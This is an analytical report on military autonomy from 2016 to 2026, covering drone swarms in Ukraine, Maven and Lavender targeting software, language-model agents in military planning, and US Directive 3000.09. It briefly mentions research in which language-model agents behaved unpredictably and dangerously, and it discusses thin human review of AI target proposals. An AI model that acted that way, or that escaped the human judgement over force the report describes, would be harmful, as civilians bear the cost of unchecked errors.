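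Even a small group of drones can save labour. Kupriienko said the software had cut the people needed for a mission from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. That gives a short-staffed army a reason to adopt it, whether or not theorists would call the drones a swarm.

Outside observers disagree about whether deployed weapons communicate and divide tasks among themselves. Militarnyi says Swarmer's software shows real elements of swarm behaviour, such as dividing reconnaissance and strike roles and reacting to losses, but notes that its use remains tactical. RUSI is more sceptical. It finds that swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine, and a Ukrainian specialist told RUSI that a combat swarm was still "the holy grail". RUSI instead describes current technology as one operator controlling many machines.

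These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because RUSI is asking about scale and collective reactions to new situations, while the Journal reported on three drones that divided one attack. If a swarm only has to exchange information and reassign tasks, Swarmer's groups probably qualify as small fielded swarms. The evidence that they are used regularly is good, since both a soldier and the company have described it. The evidence that they reassign tasks after a loss is weaker, because no independent observer has published a record of drones doing so under fire.

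Ukraine's government describes a simpler system as new. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) announced that the ministry was working to spread software for controlling groups of drones. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator switches between them to steer by hand in the final minutes. One battalion used the system to double its cargo deliveries within a month.

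In that description, no drone takes over another's task. The ministry had a reason to advertise its technology, yet it was celebrating shared routing for deliveries, which suggests that collective attacks were still far from routine across the army.

### Auterion's tests

Auterion, an American-German company, launched its rival software, Nemyx, in September 2025. Auterion (2025) presented Nemyx as a way to make drones from different manufacturers act as a single unit, and included a video of a group attacking two tanks at once.

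That December, the company tested Nemyx with eight small attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft. Biggs (2025), in *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*, reports that people set the target while the software handled the timing and divided the targets among the drones. On 13 January 2026, one operator used three drones to hit three targets at the same time in a test with live explosives at a military range in Florida. The company called this a global first, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

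The Florida test showed that one person can direct several armed drones at once. It is weaker evidence that the drones can divide a task, because three drones with three assigned objectives had little left to divide. Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation and formation.

The same question arises over a demonstration on a Maryland farm, described in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a translation of an article by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Five drones took off in formation. An operator viewed an old British tank through the lead drone's camera, picked five separate patches of the image and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank with chalk instead of explosives. The operator had chosen every point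 of impact, so at most the software worked out which drone would hit which point.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's equipment had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helped to recognise the target. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. Bloomberg reported that these drones operate individually, not in groups. On the public evidence, Nemyx has been used as a swarm only in demonstrations.

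The Pentagon is testing Nemyx alongside other companies' products in a competition called Swarm Forge. In a June 2026 trial, drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. Human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the software had made the error because it had earlier been trained to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. The official did not identify the companies responsible, so it is unclear whether Nemyx was involved.

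Cooperation can be dangerous when one drone acts on another's mistake. If a drone reports a civilian pickup as a military vehicle, an auction that assigns tasks may send the best-placed armed drone to attack it, because the auction does not check whether the task is a mistake. Requiring a second drone to identify the vehicle independently could help, but two drones trained on the same images may make the same error.

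By August 2026 the Pentagon had found no single company that could supply everything it wanted, and it planned to combine several companies' work. Participants were still struggling with radio links and with fitting enough computing power into small drones.

### Shahed salvos and Operation Spiderweb

Russia sends far larger groups of drones than either company's software has coordinated in combat. Its factories build thousands of Shahed-type attack drones a month, and a single raid may involve hundreds. News reports often call these raids swarms.

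In August 2026, Militarnyi found no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds negotiate targets, redistribute missions after losses or reorganise an attack in flight. The drones generally follow routes that people assigned. The effect of the attacks comes from the number of drones and from preparation. Russian planners vary the routes and heights and mix in decoys, so that Ukrainian crews waste interceptors on drones without warheads.

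Some decoys may relay communications during complicated raids. This would link part of a raid into a network that could later support reassigning tasks, but a relay can carry a human operator's orders as easily as messages between drones. The absence of evidence that drones coordinate among themselves counts for more than it would for a secret missile, because Ukraine has recovered parts from many Russian drones and has a strong interest in warning its allies about a new ability. Still, a software update could add this ability without changing the drone's appearance.

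RUSI refers to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and attributes this to a lack of good mission-planning software. With such software, one operator could direct tens of long-range drones and prepare a large raid faster, but the drones would still be a salvo, not a swarm.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb shows how much a group of weapons can achieve when people do the planning. On 1 June 2025, 117 small drones attacked Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. The drones travelled in wooden sheds on the backs of lorries. Ukrainian agents had hired the drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying. After the lorries parked near the bases, the shed roofs opened and the drones flew out.

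Preparations had taken 18 months. People selected the bases and aircraft, smuggled the drones into Russia, arranged the lorries and chose the moment of attack. The drones did none of this mission-level planning, which involved comparing alternatives and deceiving an enemy.

Accounts of the raid's final minutes vary. Scientific American uses the raid as an example of drones with pre-programmed targets, while RUSI describes the drones as partially autonomous, with autopilot software and machine vision. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said that as many operators as drones took part. These accounts are compatible if people flew the drones and software steadied them or took over when the link failed. None of the accounts implies that the drones divided the targets among themselves.

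### Whether the 2016 finding on communication still holds

In Roff's survey, a weapon scored a point for communication if it could pass data to another machine. A year later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found systems in service that could do this, though some may have been unarmed. Russian accounts have long said that the Soviet P-700 Granit anti-ship missile, which entered service in the 1980s, flies in groups in which one missile finds the ships and sends their positions to the rest. The claim is hard to check, but it concerns the kind of weapon Roff was looking for. "Few, if any" was therefore probably too strong for communication even in 2016, and "if any" is no longer defensible now that Swarmer is in regular use in Ukraine.

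If communication means dividing tasks, the finding has held up better, and "few" is still accurate. No weapon in service was publicly known to divide tasks in 2016 or 2017. Swarmer's groups of drones now appear to do it in combat. Nemyx has done it only in tests, and in the largest raids of the war the weapons still follow routes that people assigned.

Swarmer designed its software to run on almost any drone, so the same drone model would score a point for sharing information if it had the software installed and none if it didn't.

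## Planning by software outside the weapon

If an army moved a cruise missile's route planner to a server at headquarters and loaded the finished route before launch, the missile could no longer change course by itself. A survey that scores each weapon separately would therefore give it a lower score for planning, even though the same program still planned the route and people did no more of the planning than before.

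Much of the planning for a strike already happens away from the weapon. Decision-support software proposes targets, plans or assignments to commanders, and it has spread much faster than swarms or uncrewed fighters. A survey that covers only individual weapons leaves out this software.

### One target's path through the network

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the American system using Pentagon demonstrations and documents from Palantir, the data company that builds it. By that account, if a mobile rocket launcher stopped at the edge of a wood, Maven would handle it roughly as follows.

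Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to gather this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said gathering it took 97% of their time and left 3% for analysis.

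Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects each label, a necessary check because the software is often wrong. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, though newer models probably do better.

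If the analyst confirms the launcher, another program proposes a unit to strike it, and this step comes closest to planning. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls the program the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. The program ranks the available units by factors such as how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they would need.

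Assigning units to targets may still be a very short plan. Suppose an aircraft could hit a launcher in four minutes and an artillery battery could hit it in six. The aircraft is faster, but if only its heavy bomb can break a bunker that also has to be hit, it is better to give the launcher to the battery and save the aircraft for the bunker. A program that ranks units for one target at a time would still pick the aircraft for the launcher. The Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven show a user comparing units for a single target, which is evidence that Maven can rank units but only weak evidence that it can plan a day of strikes.

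A commander then approves the strike, and the battery fires a guided rocket that flies to the coordinates by satellite navigation. The rocket would score zero for self-determination. Everything that resembled planning happened before launch, and software did part of it.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of Maven's targeting software in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did during the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A senior targeting officer in the corps estimated that one analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with the software and 30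 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

Maven is already in regular combat use, and the US military used it on a far larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of users doubled between January and September. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

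Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine, so the totals don't mean that software found 13,000 new targets in 38 days. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. People may therefore examine a fixed site on and off for years, while they spend only a minute or two on a launcher that has just appeared.

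More time did not prevent the campaign's worst known error, a missile strike on a girls' school in the southern city of Minab on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports put it above 170. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noted that it was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database.

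Semafor's sources blame people for the strike. O'Connor cites media reports that also mention over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much human error and over-reliance on AI each contributed. But there is good evidence that the database contained an error. Such an error limits what human review can achieve, because a reviewer checking a target against a wrong record may do no better with two days than with twenty seconds.

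Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

### Targeting software in Gaza

Israel's software raises the same issue more sharply because some of it proposes individual people as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a program called the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that six Israeli intelligence officers said the army used Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" then helped the army attack these people at home.

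The officers' accounts of the approval stage are the most detailed public evidence on how people treat such proposals. In the first weeks of the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer recalls spending about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to make sure it was a man. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* repeats the stated aim of removing the "human bottleneck".

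The army disputes this account, saying in a reply quoted by The Conversation that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. Another Israeli intelligence officer had said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". The army may be describing its rule, and the officer what happened in practice. The 20-second figure also comes from one person describing one stage, and someone else may have examined the same target earlier. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

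Lavender takes over more of the choice of target than a drone that picks one tank out of five, because "tank" is a fairly clear category, whereas "member of an armed group" depends on how the software weighs indirect evidence. If it rated people from 0 to 100 and the army attacked those above 90, an officer who lowered the threshold to 80 might add thousands of names to the list without anyone having looked at any of the people added.

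But an officer sets that threshold, and people also made other choices that had little to do with AI. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army preferred to use unguided bombs, which can destroy a whole building, against alleged junior militants. Under stricter rules, the same list of names would have led to a different campaign.

### How far language-model agents have entered military planning

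An agent here is a program built on a language model that uses other software to carry out a task with several steps. Agents could do more planning than ranking units for a target, because a language model can draft a whole course of action. By late 2026, the evidence for this was strongest for staff work.

The start-up Edgerunner AI released one such staff tool, WarClaw, in spring 2026. Former military operators trained it on tasks from their own work. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) contrasts it with research in which agents built from well-known language models behaved unpredictably and dangerously even in harmless settings. Palantir's documents also list a tool for analysing uploaded documents and a Maven Agent Studio, which gives users interactive assistants.

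Some US commands use AI to produce more options for moving and supplying troops, according to AI Catalog's summary of a DefenseScoop report. This is planning, but the summary names no system, so the software may not be an agent. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* proposes similar help for the staff who plan each day's air sorties. CSET says their planning cycle takes 72 hours and thinks software could shorten it. Such a program would have to weigh hundreds of targets against one another, including the bunker and the launcher. The US Army is still prototyping its own command software, and the AI company Scale AI describes agents that coordinate strategies at machine speed "when fully developed".

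Palantir has demonstrated software that does more. In a 2023 video, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces, receives several courses of action and acts on parts of one from the same screen, including sending a drone for a closer look. CSIS calls the scenario notional, and the video showed features that were still planned at the time. In a Palantir example from March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps to people, but the example doesn't show it commanding armed drones.

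Anthropic's Claude is the language model whose operational use is best documented. CSIS cites reporting that the Pentagon used it through Maven in the war against Iran. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of a larger system and warns against picturing it as the system that chooses targets. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop courses of action. No public account shows which of these tasks Claude did during the war, so its role in planning is much less well established than its presence in Maven.

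In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the limits of that role. The Pentagon wanted a contract that would allow "any lawful use" of Claude and drop earlier restrictions, including one on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

In June 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) announced Agent Network, a programme that brings agents closer to targeting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that testing will continue throughout development. It lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, but not Central Command,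 which was running the war against Iran. The release is good evidence that the programme exists, but not that agents had planned any strikes. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

### Whether to judge the weapon or the network

The argument for treating a weapon and its network as one system is that destroying a launcher takes both Maven to find it and a guided rocket to hit it. The same person presses the same button whether the computer is in the rocket's nose or in a tent 50 kilometres away, so it would be odd if the computer's location decided whether the pair counted as autonomous. CSIS's earlier proposal to count the whole kill chain as a weapon system follows the same reasoning. By that standard, armed forces have already fielded weapon systems that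 plan which unit should strike which target, and when.

Defenders of the software reply that a program that recommends targets is no more a weapon than a staff officer who does the same job. Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system, and Pentagon officials stress that it neither selects nor removes targets by itself. Erskine and Miller likewise regard people as the final decision-makers when software only advises. The defenders are also claiming that people still set the goals, which is a factual question separate from whether a legal definition should cover advisory software.

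The war against Iran largely supports that claim. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Maven proposed targets within a campaign that people had chosen, whereas a system that set goals in the stronger sense would have had to evaluate whether striking targets was still the way to win.

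Agents that scan intelligence continuously make it harder to separate planning from setting goals, because they determine which options a commander sees. If an agent offers three ways to attack a bridge and none to go around it, the commander can reject all three but hasn't been shown the alternative. The agent has then influenced the goal, though it becomes the commander's goal only when the commander adopts it.

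### How often people overrule the software

It matters little that software only advises if people accept whatever it proposes. Erskine and Miller describe automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

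Neither the American nor the Israeli armed forces appear to have published how often their officers reject the software's proposals. That figure alone would not show how carefully officers review them, because a low rate could mean either good software or careless reviewers. It has to be compared with the software's error rate. The +972 investigation reported that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean about 100 errors in a list of 1,000 names. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the people wrongly listed are women. Officers who check only for sex would reject those 20, or 2% of the list, and about 8% of the 980 names they approved would be wrong. Officers who examine the intelligence might catch 80 of the errors and mistakenly reject 45 correct names. They would reject 12.5% of the list, and about 2% of the 875 names they approved would be wrong.

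If the officers' accounts from Gaza are accurate, they checked little beyond the target's sex. They had the authority to refuse a strike, but lacked the time and information to know when they should. For those strikes, saying that "the software only advised" is more accurate about who was formally responsible than about who chose the target.

The evidence on Maven is more mixed. If its labels are still wrong as often as they were in the 2024 data, analysts would have to be rejecting or correcting many of them, and a low rejection rate would be alarming. Human commanders also rejected the civilian pickup trucks that drones proposed as targets in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, although people have more time in a trial than in a war. The known failure at Minab was instead wrong information in the database that the reviewers relied on.

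*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI targeting reduced harm to civilians in the first American experiments with it in Somalia, although supporters of such software expect it to make targeting more accurate. People make grave errors without AI too. O'Connor cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed the error on an overwhelmed crew.

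The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that policies must state why a person should be involved and what that person should do, according to PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* (2025). Someone assigned to catch the software's errors needs time and information that did not come from the software, while someone assigned to bear responsibility needs real power to refuse. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Maven can already store a damage assessment for each strike, so the Pentagon could compare what the software proposed, what officers approved and what the weapons hit.

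## Why weapons that set their own goals have not been fielded

No public source documents a weapon in service that sets its own goals, although staff software can draft a course of action and some drones can identify a tank. Engineers may be unable to build one that works, testers may have no way to approve it, lawyers may object to it, commanders may not want it, or an army may have one and keep it secret. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Better AI should remove the obstacle if it is technical, but if commanders don't want such a weapon, better AI should lead to systems that plan better, not ones that set their own goals.

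### Context and vague orders

To choose its own task, a weapon would have to do much more than check whether an object fits a target profile. For example, it would have to recognize that a bridge no longer matters once the enemy's reinforcements have turned back. Machines still make mistakes on easier tasks, such as telling one kind of vehicle from another. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, drones doing that task proposed attacking civilian pickups.

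Even a fairly precise order leaves gaps. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually. An officer could ask the brigade or guess what it intended. Somebody has to settle such questions for a machine beforehand, and a broader order, such as holding a river line, raises many more of them.

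Suppose designers score a weapon's options for holding the river at 50 points for every hour of delay to the enemy and 10 for every vehicle destroyed. Destroying the bridge would delay the enemy by six hours, worth 300 points. Attacking the approaching column would destroy 12 vehicles and cause a two-hour delay, worth 220. Anything the designers forgot to score counts as zero, including an intact bridge, so the weapon destroys the bridge, which its own army had planned to cross the next day. If they had given an intact bridge 100 points, attacking the column would have scored higher, by 320 to 300.

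Language models have weakened this explanation, because they can interpret orders written in ordinary words without being given a score for every outcome. But a model that usually drafts good plans for a staff officer, who can reject the bad ones, may still be too unreliable for a weapon, because nobody reviews a goal that a missile adopts after it has lost contact.

### What testers would have to show

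The number of situations a weapon may face grows much faster than the number of conditions that can vary. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, jamming or civilians nearby, combine into about a billion situations. A simulator that ran 1,000 a second would take 12 days to run them all. With forty conditions, it would take about 35 years.

Testers can estimate how reliable a weapon is without trying every situation. If they draw trials at random from the situations the weapon will meet, about 3,000 in a row without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, however many situations exist.

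The harder problem for testing is that an enemy looks for situations the weapon handles badly, so randomly chosen tests can't represent what it will face in war. Earlier successful trials also no longer count once the software changes, so a weapon that revised its own goals in flight would lose its test record. Developers already avoid randomised algorithms in weapons because such algorithms make behaviour hard to predict.

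How much testing matters depends on how strict an army's standards are. An army that is losing ground may accept a weapon that peacetime testers would reject. Testing therefore explains American caution better than it explains why weapons that set their own goals are absent from Ukraine, where both sides have rushed new software into combat.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although many news reports have treated the rules as a ban. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can exercise that judgment by assessing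 the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area commanders intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Any change to the system after the first operational tests needs its own appropriate testing. Developers must also show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

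Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. Some weapons need testing but not this senior review:

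- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels by targeting objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

A warship's Phalanx gun fits the description of a supervised defence. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, as recorded in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

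The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems to exclude software that only advises commanders, even when that software does more planning than any weapon the directive covers.

A weapon that changed its own goals would have trouble passing review. Officials approve a weapon for particular missions, targets and surroundings, and a substantially different version needs a new review. If a weapon approved to attack a list of radars added bridges to that list during a mission, it would exceed its approval. A weapon that chose among several tasks the reviewers had already approved might still be acceptable.

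The Pentagon says little about its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have stopped any weapon. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged developers from proposing some weapons.

### Whether the rules have changed

The 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without adding major limits. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review.

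On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest available.

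The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for rigorous testing. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would manage the risks if a quick revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

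The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that would put the review process into law. The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the weapons, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

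### Roff's argument about weapons that learn

Roff set out a legal objection in *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, a paper for the December 2016 CCW conference. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the expected military gain, and take precautions. If people have to make these judgements, a commander must be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. Article 36 reports Roff's conclusion that weapons that learn would be unacceptable because their likely effects would be too hard to know.

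The objection to weapons that learn is strongest when they learn what to attack. A weapon that only learned to steer better in a crosswind would not undermine the commander's judgement. A commander could limit the harm from more troubling learning by confining the weapon to an empty stretch of sea. The objection therefore supports limits on what weapons may learn and where militaries may use them more clearly than it supports a ban on all learning.

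Letting a weapon set its own goals makes it harder for a commander to judge the risk to civilians. Attacking a bridge guarded by two soldiers at night poses a very different risk from attacking a column passing through a village. A commander who doesn't know which target the weapon will select has to judge both attacks, and any others it might carry out.

Roff thought a weapon that plans could be entirely permissible. Her later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, *Magnifying human confusion*, gives the example of an imaginary aircraft that flies to a given place, assesses the threats there, picks a munition, attacks and flies home. In her view, human control consists of rules and procedures and does not require a person to pull the trigger. The dispute is over which tasks a commander may delegate.

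The essay also draws on two ideas from American military doctrine. Positive control means ensuring that forces carry out their instructions, and negative control means preventing unauthorised use. A weapon that abandoned its task for another could violate both by leaving an order undone and carrying out an attack nobody had authorised.

The legal argument explains the absence of weapons that set their own goals only in countries whose governments follow the law. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, the law should not have stopped those competitors from fielding such weapons, yet none of them is publicly known to have done so.

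### Whether commanders want such a weapon

Commanders expect their orders to be carried out, so a weapon that chose a different task would seem faulty to them. But armies do give people vague orders. An officer ordered to hold a river line may decide alone whether to attack the bridge or the column, and many armies encourage that kind of initiative. The officer has trained with the commander, can answer questions about the decision and can face a court martial for a bad one.

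Keeping the choice of task at headquarters also has a practical advantage. A weapon most needs to choose its own task after losing contact, when it has the least information about the rest of the battle. For example, it cannot find out that friendly troops have just reached a bridge it might attack. While the link works, headquarters can make the choice with more information. The best case for a goal-setting weapon would be one that spends weeks out of contact, such as an uncrewed submarine, because its original orders might no longer make sense.

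Armed forces have limited their use of even the autonomous abilities their weapons already have. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets by themselves. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Early versions of another American weapon, the Switchblade 600, could follow a selected target after losing their radio link, but operators mostly piloted them until the final dive.

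These cases show that a weapon's software does not determine how much independence an army gives it. They are weaker evidence that commanders would never want to give weapons more independence. Just Security says such policies often result from remaining technical limitations, so commanders who refuse an unreliable weapon today might accept a reliable one.

### Secret weapons

A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has still said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Just Security found no reports that the United States deploys fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no official statement that it doesn't.

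Official assurances can also be misleading. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have been describing actual practice, but the Congressional Research Service says the directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean that a human must be in the loop.

Secrecy is a better explanation for a weapon in storage than for one in daily use. Armies in Ukraine constantly recover wreckage, and some of it contains readable software. An army could hide a goal-setting function for years in a missile it had never fired, but would have more trouble hiding one in a drone model whose units crashed on enemy territory every week. Outsiders would also learn little from an unused function about whether commanders trusted it.

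### Jamming, speed and too few operators

Three pressures push armies towards more autonomy, and they don't all push towards goal setting.

Jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. In its primer, the Congressional Research Service names operations without reliable communications as the main expected use of autonomous weapons. The Russian V2U can keep working without a radio link, and the drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Both need enough autonomy to finish their assigned task, but they don't need to choose a new one.

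Simple rules suit weapons that must respond quickly. A ship that detects a missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, has 20 seconds before it arrives. A crew has little time to confirm each shot, but a gun with fixed rules can respond at once. A machine that first considered whether defending the ship was the best goal would use up some of those 20 seconds.

The shortage of operators pushes armies further toward broad orders. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person can manage ten. With a hundred drones, the same person has three seconds for each in those five minutes. Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator", and an operator with that many machines has to give orders to groups. Those orders will tend to be broader, which is how Roff expected armies to arrive at "vaguer tasks".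 Still, software can divide a broad order among a hundred drones without choosing the order's purpose, much as drones in an auction divide a search area that people have drawn.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its purpose is to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a remedy for a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

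The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, with a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that sets three early deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics
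- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's legal powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander

According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law. A Senate committee had already recommended a robotics command in June, so the idea has support beyond Hegseth's office.

All this is good evidence of demand for uncrewed weapons, especially cheap ones in large numbers. The memo describes the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It also refers to adaptation, which in Hegseth's speech meant soldiers, engineers and companies changing their equipment quickly, not weapons rewriting their own instructions. The published wording contains no request for a machine that chooses its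 own task.

A mission statement is a poor place to look for software requirements, so the lack of any mention of goal setting is weak evidence by itself. But the emphasis on cost makes goal setting less likely, because the computer and sensors needed to judge a whole battle would raise the price of every drone, while the same software at headquarters could serve thousands of them.

### Checking the predictions against 2016 to 2026

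| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Armies try to build goal setters, fail, and succeed as AI improves | AI improved enormously, but no public programme has tried to field one |
| Testing | Goal setters appear first in armies that accept less testing | Wartime drones began to select targets and divide tasks, but not to set goals |
| Law | Goal setters appear first in states that take the law lightly | No state is publicly known to have one |
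| No demand | Planning improves and goal setting stays with people | This happened |
| Secrecy | Wreckage or leaks eventually reveal a goal setter | Nothing public so far |

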